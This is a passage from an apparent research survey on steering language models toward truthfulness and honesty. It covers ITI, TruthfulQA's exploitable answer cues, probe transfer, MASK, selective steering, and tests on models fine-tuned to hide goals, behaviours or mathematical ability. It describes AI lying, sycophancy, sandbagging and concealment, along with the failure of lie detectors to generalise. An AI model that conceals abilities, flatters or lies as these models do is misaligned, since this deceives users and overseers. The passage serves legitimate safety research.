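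Multiplying the two scores stops a model from getting full marks by always declining to answer, but it doesn't check whether the answers are correct. Li and colleagues published LLaMA's answers with and without steering, which show what the judge accepted. One group of 23 questions describes a person who shares a first name with someone more famous. For eight of these questions, the judge marked the unsteered answer false and the steered answer true, but none of the eight steered answers gives the right name. Asked about the software entrepreneur Elon Gasper, the unsteered model answered "Elon Musk" and the judge marked it false. The steered model gave a short biography of Elon Musk and the judge marked it true. In two of the other answers, the steered model said that it had no comment or that the answer wasn't known, and in another it gave only the word "Jennifer", which was already in the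 question.

Some of the answers that passed were false. One answer from the steered model was that Salieri was not a contemporary of Mozart, which the judge counted as an improvement on the answer that Salieri killed Mozart. Another gave Auckland as the capital of New Zealand and was marked true.

The results for superstitions are much better. Steering changed 8 of 22 answers from false to true and none from true to false. When asked what happens if you walk under a ladder, the unsteered model predicted bad luck, while the steered model said that nothing happens. Lin and colleagues designed the benchmark for this kind of question, and ITI seems to have worked as intended here. However, at least one of the eight changed answers is doubtful, because in it the model warns that stepping on cracks in the pavement may break your leg.

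### Prompting, damage to ordinary text, and transfer

Putting example questions and answers in the prompt worked better than ITI. It gave LLaMA a true\*informative score of 49.5%, against 43.5% for ITI, with no loss of informativeness. Li and colleagues present ITI as something to add to a prompt, since the two methods are compatible, but adding it raised the score by only 1.9 points, to 51.4%.

That is less than the variation between runs. For the version of ITI trained on half the questions, the paper lists a standard deviation of 0.0495 in true\*informative across five runs, under a heading marked as a percentage. Read as a percentage, 0.0495 would be smaller than the effect of a single question out of 817, which is 0.12 percentage points. The figure is more likely a fraction of 1, or about 5 points. ITI's 13-point gain over the unsteered model is still convincing, but its 6-point deficit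 against prompting is less certain, and the 1.9-point gain from combining ITI with prompting could easily be noise.

Li and colleagues measured ITI's effect on ordinary text using cross-entropy and KL divergence on web pages. Cross-entropy rose from 2.16 to 2.48 for LLaMA, from 2.56 to 2.92 for Alpaca, and from 2.63 to 3.36 for Vicuna. Raising e to the power of the cross-entropy gives the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain. This number rose from about 9 to 12 for LLaMA and doubled from about 14 to 29 for Vicuna. The KL divergence was 0.40 for LLaMA, slightly more than if every choice between two equally likely tokens had become a 90–10 choice. It was 0.61 for Alpaca and 1.41 for Vicuna. Li and colleagues describe these side effects as relatively small, which is hard to accept for Vicuna, the model with the highest TruthfulQA score and the largest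 change on ordinary text.

Restricting the edit to a few heads helped. When Li and colleagues shifted every head, the best true\*informative score was 35.4%, compared with 42.3% for the selected heads under the same test procedure. They also tried selecting individual values across all the heads instead of whole heads. This gave a higher truth score, 55.3%, but the implied informativeness was only 71%, and the KL divergence reached 1.95.

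ITI also improved results on three other tests without any new tuning. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real Google searches), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA (trivia questions), and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU (academic knowledge). For the first two, GPT-4 wrote one plausible false answer to each question, and the model scored a point if it gave the true answer a higher probability. The vector therefore did not damage the model's ability to recognise facts in these tests. The results don't show whether the steered model would write true answers, since Li and colleagues only tested its choice among given answers. Li and colleagues suggest that MMLU had the largest proportional gain because its format resembles TruthfulQA's.

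### Answers that give themselves away

If TruthfulQA's true and false answers differ in style, a steering vector built from them will encode style as well as truthfulness.

*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) gave the first warning about the multiple-choice version. It showed that a simple decision procedure could in theory choose the right option 79.6% of the time without seeing the question. The procedure relies on two common test-taking tricks. If two options mean the same thing, neither can be the only correct answer. If five options describe different disasters and the sixth is that nothing will happen, the sixth is probably right. When Gemini carried out the procedure, it got about two-thirds of the answers right.

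Neither trick can explain ITI's results, because both require seeing the answer options together. The generation track has no options, and Li and colleagues' multiple-choice test presents each answer separately. The tricks are a more serious problem for the many later papers that show a model all the options and ask it to pick one.

In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded with a version that pairs each correct answer with a single incorrect one. They chose the incorrect answers by hand to express the relevant misconception and, where possible, to match the correct answer in format and length. Models' scores on the old and new versions were very highly correlated, and nearly all the models did better with two options, whereas they should have done worse if they had been using the extra options as clues. Evans and colleagues concluded that past results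 were probably valid but still recommended the new version in case future models learned to use such clues.

A model can still pick the correct answer from the two options alone. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small language model on half of the revised benchmark to choose between the two answers without seeing the question. It was right 83% of the time on the other half. They caution that a model doesn't necessarily use such shortcuts when it can see the question. The 83% also doesn't measure how badly the benchmark is designed, because a language model, like a person, can use general knowledge to mark a sentence such as "cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" false without seeing the question.

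*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) tested a classifier that used no factual knowledge. Its only inputs were six measurements of each answer: the number of negative words, whether it opens with one, the amount of hedging, the word count, the average word length, and the variety of words. It separated true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy on the revised benchmark. The number of negative words mattered most, and removing it lowered accuracy to 62.5%. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that a negative answer is often appropriate in a test about misconceptions. But this means a model could raise its score by becoming more inclined to deny things.

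In their experiment most relevant to steering, Namjoo and colleagues tested classifiers of the same general kind as ITI's probes. They trained a linear classifier on the internal representations of TruthfulQA's answers in each of nine unmodified language and text-embedding models. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new answer pairs with the usual cues reversed, so that the false answer was longer, hedged and negative, and the true one was a bare positive statement. Five of the nine classifiers did worse than chance. The one trained on Llama 3.2 3B was right only 26.7% of the time, which means it usually chose the false answer because that answer was worded like a true one.

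When the same classifiers were trained on the 476 pairs left after removing those with the strongest cues, Llama's accuracy rose to 45.0%, and the changes for the other eight ranged from a slight fall to a 21-point gain. Removing those pairs made no clear difference on another 131 pairs with naturally written answers, where accuracy was mostly between 60% and 68% with either training set. So a truth classifier trained on TruthfulQA is far from reliable on ordinary factual questions, even when nobody is trying to trick it.

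Namjoo and colleagues did not steer any models, so their results don't prove that ITI's vector contains a tendency to deny. But some of LLaMA's answers suggest that it does. In one, the false denial "He was not a contemporary of Mozart" replaced a false accusation. Many of the genuine improvements are also denials, such as the statement that tin-foil hats do not block radio waves, and a vector that promotes denial would produce these too.

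*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* acknowledges that scores also depend on background knowledge. Larger models no longer tend to do worse, as they did early on, and the most capable models now often score highest. Comparing one model with and without steering avoids most of this problem, because the model's knowledge stays the same.

Researchers still use both versions of the benchmark. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) and *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) use the two-option release, while *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes GPT judges to grade written answers. Other papers steer something else and use TruthfulQA to check for side effects. A gain reported "on TruthfulQA" can therefore refer to quite different tests.

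Chandak and colleagues suggest a better way of grading, in which the model answers without seeing any options and a second model checks whether the answer matches a reference. On a set of mathematics problems with a multiple-choice version, agreement with the true results was 0.97 for this method and 0.26 for multiple choice, where 1 is complete agreement. This method would have rejected all eight of LLaMA's improved answers about people with famous namesakes. It would also penalise a model for admitting ignorance, so a test of truthfulness would have to count those replies separately.

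### Optimised vectors in Gemini

At Google DeepMind, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja tried truthfulness steering on Gemini 1.5, a much more capable model than LLaMA. They used a method called BiDPO, which finds the vector by training rather than by subtracting averages. It repeatedly adjusts the vector so that adding it makes the correct answer more likely and the incorrect one less likely, while subtracting it does the opposite. They trained on 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and scaled the vector to about 5% of the residual stream's typical norm.

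On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the steering vector raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 16 points. The obvious alternative, putting the same 256 questions and answers in the prompt, raised it by only 4 points, from 74.6% to 78.8%. Steering also left most other abilities roughly unchanged.

Google then updated the model. Steering worked as well on the second version as on the first, raising accuracy from 75% to 92.6%, but the prompt with 256 examples and a light form of fine-tuning each reached 95%. The validation set had only 256 questions, so a difference of 2.4 points is too small to show that prompting was better. Even so, there was no longer a reason to steer, since anyone can write a prompt without access to the model's activations. The new version was much better at learning from examples, and Turner and Kurzeja later concluded that the first had been unusually poor at it. They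 ended the project and described the result as largely negative.

The team also had Gemini write answers to the TruthfulQA questions without seeing the options. On the first version, an LLM judge preferred the steered model's answer 56.6% of the time. On the second, steering made the written answers slightly worse, which Turner and Kurzeja confirmed by rating the pairs blind. So although the vector added 17.6 points in multiple choice, it did not make the model more truthful when it wrote its own answers.

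In an early experiment on the first version of TruthfulQA, a vector trained for a single step on one question raised accuracy on the other questions by more than 10 points. Either the vector brought out knowledge the model already had, or it pushed the model towards some pattern that the correct options share. After the researchers found how easily the dataset could be gamed, they could no longer rule out the second explanation. An apparent improvement on HaluEval, a test of recognising made-up answers, turned out to come from reversed labels. Turner and Kurzeja wrote that it was hard to draw firm conclusions because TruthfulQA might not measure truthfulness.

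Prompting had already beaten ITI on LLaMA in 2023. In both cases, steering looked impressive next to the unmodified model but much less so next to a good prompt that used the same data. A comparison without such a prompt provides little evidence about whether steering is worth using.

Some later variants of ITI improve on it by changing where they intervene. An attention head computes queries, which help determine which earlier tokens it attends to, and values, which carry the information it passes on. *DISCO* (2025) steers the queries and values instead of the head's output. It found that concepts were easy to separate in a larger share of the query and value spaces than of the head outputs, and it beat the alternatives in 13 of 16 experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

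### What the experiment shows about causes

Li and colleagues asked whether their directions cause true answers or merely correlate with them. They compared several directions in LLaMA, each at its best steering strength.

| Direction | Strength α | True\*informative (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 30.5 | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 0.02 |
| Found without truth labels | 5 | 33.4 | 0.06 |
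| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8 | 0.06 |
| Difference in means | 20 | 42.3 | 0.27 |

Random directions had almost no effect, while the difference in means added nearly 12 points, so something specific to that direction changes the answers. However, the control is less strict than it looks because α is measured in standard deviations. Activations usually vary more in some directions than in others, so 20 standard deviations along a random direction may be a much shorter step than 20 along the difference in means. A fairer control would use steps of equal length.

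Comparing probe weights with the difference in means is more informative. A probe's weights are by design the direction that best separates true answers from false ones, yet steering along them added only about 4 points. Li and colleagues infer that the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes true answers. This undermines ITI's use of probe accuracy to decide which heads to change.

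Truth also didn't occupy a single direction. Li and colleagues trained a second probe on the same head, with its direction constrained to be perpendicular to the first, and it still did better than chance. They add that any shift in such a complicated space will also distort other information, and that the architecture makes a surgical intervention impossible. They think ITI works because the model is robust to disturbances in individual heads, but a coordinated shift across many heads changes its overall behaviour.

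The multiple-choice results give a further reason to doubt that ITI made LLaMA favour true statements in general. If it had, the true reference answers should have become more probable than the false ones more often. With 5% of the questions as training data, ITI raised the share of true written answers from 31.6% to 49.1%, but multiple-choice accuracy only rose from 25.7% to 25.9%. Example answers in the prompt produced almost the same share of true written answers and raised multiple-choice accuracy to 32.5%. With more training data, ITI raised multiple-choice accuracy by 3 to 6 points across the three models, which was still much less than the gain in written answers. One explanation is that ITI mostly made LLaMA write more cautious answers, which the judge accepts, without much changing which claims it assigned high probability.

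Li and colleagues say that they don't understand what ITI does to the model's representations, and that ITI is nowhere near enough to guarantee true answers. Their experiment tests only truthfulness, not honesty.

Comparisons with random vectors can rule out that any large push would have worked, but they can't distinguish a truth vector from a vector for caution or denial. Namjoo and colleagues' pairs with reversed cues could do this. For example, if the question is whether water expands when it freezes and the false answer is a careful denial, a truth vector should make the plain "yes" more probable relative to the denial, while a denial vector should make it less probable. It would also help to build a vector from hedged and negative sentences unrelated to truth and measure how much of ITI's gain it reproduces at the same length.

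## Whether truth and honesty directions carry over to other tests

Transfer tests can help show whether a vector built from TruthfulQA encodes truth or another feature the benchmark's correct answers share. Researchers find a direction using one kind of statement, then apply it unchanged to another kind, ideally one where a shortcut would give the wrong answer. ITI's evaluation on three other question sets, where it produced gains, was an informal test of this sort. Namjoo and colleagues ran a stricter one using answer pairs with reversed cues.

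Most transfer tests use probes, because training a probe takes much less work than steering a model and grading its answers. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A score near 0 means the probe separates true statements from false ones but ranks the false ones higher.

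### Negation, counting and arithmetic

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) found that directions learned from plain statements of fact carried over to other topics and sentence structures, which suggested that language models have a fairly general representation of truth. But Levinstein and Herrmann found that an earlier set of probes failed on negated statements. Bürger and colleagues (2024) explained such failures with two directions. The general direction separates true and false statements in the same way whatever the wording, while the separation along the polarity direction flips when the statement contains "not".

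In a simplified version, a probe trained only on statements without "not" gives a true statement of that kind a score of g + p, where g comes from the general direction and p from the polarity direction. It gives a true negated statement a score of g − p. If g = 3 and p = 1, the scores are 4 and 2, and the probe correctly classifies both statements as true. If g = 1 and p = 3, the scores are 4 and −2, and the probe wrongly classifies the negated statement as false.

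Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that whether a truth probe carries over to negated statements can depend on the layer it is trained on. They trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probe was almost perfect on new statements of this form. But in layers 4 to 10, its AUROC was about 0 on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". These early layers probably represent whether a city and a country belong together, which makes a plain statement true and a negated one false. Probes from the middle layers worked well on negated statements.

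At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more than the polarity direction. An engineer who chose layer 7 for its nearly perfect probe would therefore be steering mostly along something other than truth.

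In later layers, transfer depends on how much work it takes to check a statement. A probe trained at layer 25 on single facts also worked on pairs of facts joined by "and". It did much worse on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, even though these need the same kind of knowledge. Training on slightly harder examples didn't help. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five. One trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the activations carried the information, but along a different direction. Similarly, a probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

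One of their results supports a general direction. A probe trained on one-step arithmetic, such as 37 + 15 = 52, averaged 0.96 on the simple factual statements, which have almost nothing in common with the arithmetic except being true or false.

When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each simple factual statement, the probe's direction became almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. A vector extracted from bare statements may therefore be the wrong one for a model that is answering a user. But they didn't steer any models, and they tested their probes on statements in the prompt rather than on the model's own answers. The harder statements were also longer, which may account for some of the decline.

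### General and specialised truth directions

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that models have both general and specialised truth directions, which would explain why some transfer tests succeed and others fail. They assembled true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

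These probes failed on two kinds of lying. The first was sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Ying and colleagues asked Llama science and mathematics questions, then asked again after an invented user with relevant expertise had given an answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie, although some switches may have been sincere deference to an expert. For the second kind, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a *true* statement went against what the user expected. Probes trained on ordinary truth scored about 0.55 on both kinds. A probe trained on the pretend-dishonest set scored 0.28 on ordinary statements, presumably because it had learned to treat true statements as violations of what the user expected.

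More powerful detectors also generalize poorly. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned lie detectors on lies that open-source models had told. On unfamiliar kinds of lies, these detectors barely beat models that were only prompted to spot lies.

A general direction may exist even when transfer is poor. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets together, it did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. They cite a similar 2024 finding by Liu and colleagues, whose probes lost about 25% of their accuracy outside their training dataset but transferred well after training on more than 40 datasets.

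The angle between two probes is a poor guide to whether they will transfer, because activations vary mostly along a small number of directions. In Ying and colleagues' data, fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions mattered much. They therefore weighted the cosine by Σ, the covariance of the test activations:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Two probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) would have an ordinary cosine of −0.92, so they would look almost opposite. But if the activations have a variance of 100 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second, the weighted cosine is 0.95, and the probes classify nearly every statement the same way. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

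Training a model to be a chat assistant seems to separate sycophantic lies further from other falsehoods. Probes trained on the kinds of truth other than ethics scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama 70B, which has only learned to predict text, and 0.62 in the chat version. An honesty vector extracted from factual statements may therefore do little to reduce flattery, one of the problems people would most like it to fix.

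The general direction worked less well for steering than the specialised ones. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the difference in log-probability between the right answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. Specialised directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the right answer by about 5%. The general direction reduced it by 0.07. Even the specialised directions mostly increased the model's confidence in answers it already had right, and had almost no effect when the wrong answer was more probable before steering.

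Ying and colleagues suggest that a general probe may detect a mix of specialised directions, and that only the specialised ones affect the model's output. But their questions were all factual, which favours directions trained on facts. The direction specialised for sycophancy did even worse than the general one. As with ITI, good performance as a probe is weak evidence that a direction will steer well.

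### Transfer from one model to another

A method that works on one model may not work on another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Only one, DoLa, aims to make answers more factual. It compares the final layer's next-token predictions with those an early layer would give, and favours tokens whose probability rose between the two layers, on the assumption that factual knowledge enters in the later layers. The other two, function vectors and task vectors, get a model to perform a task without showing it examples.

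Across the three methods, many models didn't improve and some got worse. *Steering off Course* concludes that all three are extremely brittle and rest on flawed assumptions, though it tested DoLa with only some of the possible early layers. DoLa's failures are a reason to be wary of any factuality gain measured on only one or two models, including most results on truthfulness steering. They are not direct evidence against truth vectors, because DoLa doesn't add a vector to the activations.

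### How MASK separates lying from being wrong

The tests so far mostly check whether a statement is true. MASK tests honesty instead, by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts its own answers to neutral questions.

Each of MASK's 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. Ren and colleagues ask the model about it neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions when the answer is yes or no. An LLM judge reduces each reply to a value, and a program compares the values. Consistent answers count as the model's belief. A model that writes 8% in a press statement is lying if its belief is 11.4%, but is wrong and honest if its belief is 8%. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief on that question, so it cannot lie about it.

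MASK's honesty score is 1 − P(lie), where P(lie) is the share of examples in which the model lies. Evasions don't count as lies, so a model that dodged every question would score 100%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of the examples, for a score of 73.4%. But no model in the comparison stated its belief honestly in more than 46% of cases, so Claude must have evaded, or had no consistent belief, in at least 27%. A steering vector could raise this score just by making a model evasive. The score also doesn't count lies of omission.

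### Spreading the edit over the model's depth

An engineer who steers at a single layer has to find the right one. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, instead spread the intervention over many layers and made it strongest near the middle. They computed a direction for every layer from pairs of prompts asking the model to act as if it were honest or dishonest. At layer ℓ they added that layer's direction with a strength of

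α_ℓ = exp(−(ℓ − μ)² / (2σ²))

where μ is the centre of the schedule and σ its width. With μ = 16 and σ = 4, the strength is 1 at layer 16, 0.61 at layers 12 and 20, and 0.14 at layers 8 and 24.

| Model | MASK honesty, no steering | Single layer | Spread over depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.0 | 29.3 | 31.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.1 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
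| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 28.2 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |

Spreading the edit across layers improved all seven models and worked better than single-layer steering in six. Single-layer steering made two of the Qwen models less honest, so a lot can depend on the choice of layer.

The shape of the schedule mattered as well as its total strength. In Llama 3.1 8B, Góral and colleagues got a score of 38.0 with the bell-shaped schedule, 27.6 when they distributed the same total strength randomly across layers, and 24.3 when they distributed it evenly. Concentrating it in a block of neighbouring layers gave 11.9, far below the unsteered model. The differences were smaller in Qwen 2.5 7B, where the even distribution scored 31.2 and the bell-shaped schedule 33.9.

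These scores are hard to compare with those from other work on MASK. If they equalled 1 − P(lie), the unsteered Llama 3.1 8B would lie in 79% of examples, well above the 63% for Grok 2, the highest rate among the ten larger models that Ren and colleagues list. Góral and colleagues therefore probably gave no credit for evasions. If so, evasiveness can't explain the gains, which makes them more convincing. However, the team tuned the schedule on a quarter of MASK, and their average for the whole benchmark apparently includes that quarter. They also didn't test knowledge or fluency, so we don't know whether steering harmed either.

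### Steering only the tokens that look dishonest

Adding a vector to every token also changes tokens that need no correction. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested two methods that leave those tokens unchanged.

They wrote 50 scenarios in which a model has made a mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The model answered each question once under each of two system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives before a conversation starts. The prompts were identical except that one ended by telling the model to report truthfully and the other by telling it to deflect. A probe trained on the activations from these answers gave a direction of length 1, v̂, and a boundary, m. Each token has a reading ρ = h · v̂, and the two methods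 steer a token only if its reading is below m.

For comparison, Herbster and colleagues used ordinary fixed steering, which takes the difference between the average honest and dishonest readings, multiplies it by α, and adds the result to every token.

Steer-to-Target-Projection, or target steering, moves every token below the boundary to the same reading, s:

h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂, with s = μ⁺ + ασ⁺

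Here μ⁺ and σ⁺ are the mean and standard deviation of the readings from honest answers. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection, or mirror steering, reflects the token across the boundary:

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂

Suppose the boundary is 1, honest answers average 3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and dishonest answers average −1.

| Reading before steering | Fixed, α = 1 | Target, α = 10 | Mirror, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
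| −1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Fixed steering moves the already honest token from 2 to 6, while the selective methods leave it at 2. The selective methods differ most on tokens just below the boundary, where mirror steering barely moves the token and target steering moves it to 4.

Herbster and colleagues chose much larger strengths than these for honesty. Target steering used α = 36, which puts the target 36 standard deviations above the honest average. This is well past the readings of a typical honest answer, but it is less extreme than it sounds because they calculated the standard deviation from averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens. Mirror steering used α = 4, which moves a token from below the boundary to seven times as far above it. Both were the highest values they tried, so they may not have found the best ones.

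The main tests used Llama 3.3 70B. In the first, the system prompt told the model to deceive, and an LLM judge scored its honesty from 0 to 100.

| Llama 3.3 70B | Honesty when told to deceive | MASK honesty (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 53.6 | 82.2 |
| Fixed steering | 75 | 77.1 | about 69 |
| Target steering | 77 | 81.2 | 65.8 |
| Mirror steering | 62 | 75.5 | 78.9 |

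Target steering produced the most honest model but damaged its knowledge the most, lowering its MMLU score by 16 points. Herbster and colleagues explain that Llama's activations on neutral questions fall near or below the boundary, so target steering made large changes to tokens that had nothing to do with lying. Mirror steering lost only 3 points because it makes small changes near the boundary, but it restored less honesty.

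The trade-off was milder in Qwen3.6 27B. MASK honesty rose from 63.2% to 78.4% with target steering and to 76.0% with mirror steering, and neither method lowered the MMLU score by more than about 2.5 points. Fixed steering raised honesty slightly more, to 78.8%. The advantage of target and mirror steering is that they do less damage to the model's other behavior. In long conversations, for example, fixed steering made Llama repeat itself more.

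Most of the effect depended on steering the prompt as well as the answer. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens that Llama generated, its honesty score reached 38 to 42. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the instruction to deceive before the model begins to answer. Since the training pairs differed only in that instruction, the vector may partly encode being told to deceive rather than dishonesty. Wehner and colleagues warned about this confusion, and MASK is poorly suited to detect it because its pressure to lie also comes from the prompt.

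AuditBench, a test for methods of uncovering hidden behaviour, is more informative because its prompts contain no instruction to lie. Instead, its creators fine-tuned models to have a hidden behaviour and not to confess it. An AI investigator trying to discover the behaviour succeeded 42–44% of the time without steering and 83–91% of the time when it could apply Herbster and colleagues' vector. The vector therefore seems to do more than cancel an instruction to lie.

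Herbster and colleagues also steered the impostors in Among Us, a game in which impostors must deceive the crewmates to win. The crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with target steering and to 80% with mirror steering. They attribute this to honesty because, they say, neither method measurably reduced capability. But target steering lowered this model's MMLU score by 16 points, so those impostors may simply have played badly, and the 80% with mirror steering is better evidence that honesty made the difference.

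An honesty vector can still work after the model is fine-tuned, but in one test it reversed less than half of the other damage. Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on risky financial data, which made it misbehave on unrelated topics as well. Its MASK honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%, and the vector from the original model raised it to 79.4% with target steering and 74.6% with mirror steering. The share of misaligned answers to other questions had risen from 0 to 40.7%, and steering lowered it only to 24.2% and 20.8%, respectively.

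The original model scored 56.3% on MASK in this experiment and 53.6% in the earlier one. Differences of two or three points between steering methods are therefore probably not meaningful, but gains of more than 20 points are.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion about honesty steering. They compared methods on Anthropic's Claude models in five settings, including MASK. In another setting, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user appears to want to cause harm. The other three used models fine-tuned to conceal an encrypted instruction, a goal or an ability to solve mathematics problems.

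Wang and colleagues didn't let any method learn from examples of the test settings, because honesty matters most where nobody can check the answers. Fine-tuning on unrelated examples of honest behaviour raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that encourage honesty raised it to 65%. Steering did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning.

Herbster and colleagues reply that the quality of the training data and the choice of layer explain much of the gap. They report that their steering cut the rate of dishonesty on MASK by 60%, compared with 15% for Wang and colleagues' steering. The 60% is their best case, target steering on Llama, where the rate fell from 46.4% to 18.8%. Mirror steering on Llama cut the rate by 47%, and target steering on Qwen cut it by 41%.

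Both parts of the reply have some support. The best layer was about a third of the way through Llama and halfway through Qwen, so a vector could easily look useless if applied at the wrong layer. On AuditBench, the investigator found the hidden behaviour 35–39% of the time with an earlier honesty-steering tool, less often than with no steering. But Herbster and colleagues changed both the training data and the steering method, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the data contributed.

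Other evidence on the role of data is mixed. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that steering works better when the differences between positive and negative training examples point in similar directions, which fits the claim that good data matters. But when they compared seven types of training prompt, none was clearly best, even though the resulting vectors often pointed in different directions. With all seven, steering helped on average but often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual examples.

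The designs are only partly comparable. Herbster and colleagues took no examples from MASK to build their vector, consistent with Wang and colleagues' rule, but they used different models and a different steering method, and MASK is the only setting the two papers clearly share. More importantly, Herbster and colleagues showed that honesty steering can work far better than it did for Wang and colleagues, but they didn't test fine-tuning or an added honesty prompt on MASK. They therefore haven't shown that steering beats those alternatives, and that comparison was Wang and colleagues' main point.

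Their own results also suggest that prompting is hard to beat. When the system prompt told Llama to be truthful instead of deceptive, the unsteered model scored 93 for honesty, compared with 77 for the best steering method. The comparison is not quite fair, because the truthful prompt replaced the deceptive one. In practice, a safeguard may have to work while the deceptive prompt is still there, and a request for honesty would have to compete with it. It would have been easy to test this by adding such a request to the deceptive prompt.

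Góral and colleagues compared steering with fine-tuning, and steering scored higher, at 38.0 to 28.2 on Llama 3.1 8B and 33.9 to 29.8 on Qwen 2.5 7B. But they fine-tuned the models to reproduce the same contrast between honest and dishonest activations that they used for steering. Wang and colleagues' best method was to train the model to give honest answers to prompts that encourage deception. The two results don't contradict each other, because the fine-tuning procedures were quite different.

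Researchers could settle the question by building a vector, a fine-tuning set and a prompt from the same scenarios, testing all three on one model, and reporting lies, honest statements and evasions separately, along with any loss of knowledge.

Even then, tests on models trained to lie would need care. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, found that many such models don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes earlier results on detecting their lies hard to interpret. The same doubt applies to AuditBench and to three of Wang and colleagues' five settings. To look for evidence of belief in the model that conceals its mathematical ability, Wang and colleagues had it continue the conversation in the user's role. After a wrong solution, it admitted the error 77% of the time, but it also called its correct solutions wrong 40% of the time, so it's unclear how often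 it knew that an answer was false.

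## Benchmarks for steering fine-grained concepts

Fine-grained concepts are easier to grade than honesty, so researchers can test hundreds of them, and their results depend less on a lucky choice of concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for this that several later papers have adopted. They found that prompting a model to bring up a concept worked better than any steering vector they tried, and that SAE features did poorly.

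### From feature labels to test instructions

AxBench takes its concepts from the labels of SAE features. The SAEs come from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Google's Gemma models, and the labels come from Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features. Language models wrote most of the labels. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 labels per layer from layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Their published examples include "biographical information about a person", elements of C++ syntax, and "statements about the nature and condition of entities", which is so broad that it could apply to most text.

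An SAE already has a direction for each label, but the other methods need training examples. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 72 answers that included the concept, and the Gemma model itself wrote 72 ordinary answers. The whole set costs less than a cent. But different models wrote the two halves, responding to different instructions, so a difference in means probably includes some of GPT-4o-mini's style as well as the concept.

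Wu and colleagues tested each steering method by having Gemma answer ten everyday instructions per concept, such as a request to explain natural selection, while the method pushed it towards the concept. They ran every method at 14 strengths, used five of the instructions to choose its best strength for each concept, and scored it on the other five. For comparison, they had GPT-4o-mini write a short prompt telling Gemma to bring up the concept, and placed it before each instruction.

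Splitting the instructions prevents a method from benefiting from a strength that happened to do well on the scored answers. However, with only five answers for choosing among 14 strengths, the choice will sometimes be poor. This puts steering at a slight disadvantage to prompting and fine-tuning, which have no strength to choose.

### How AxBench scores an answer

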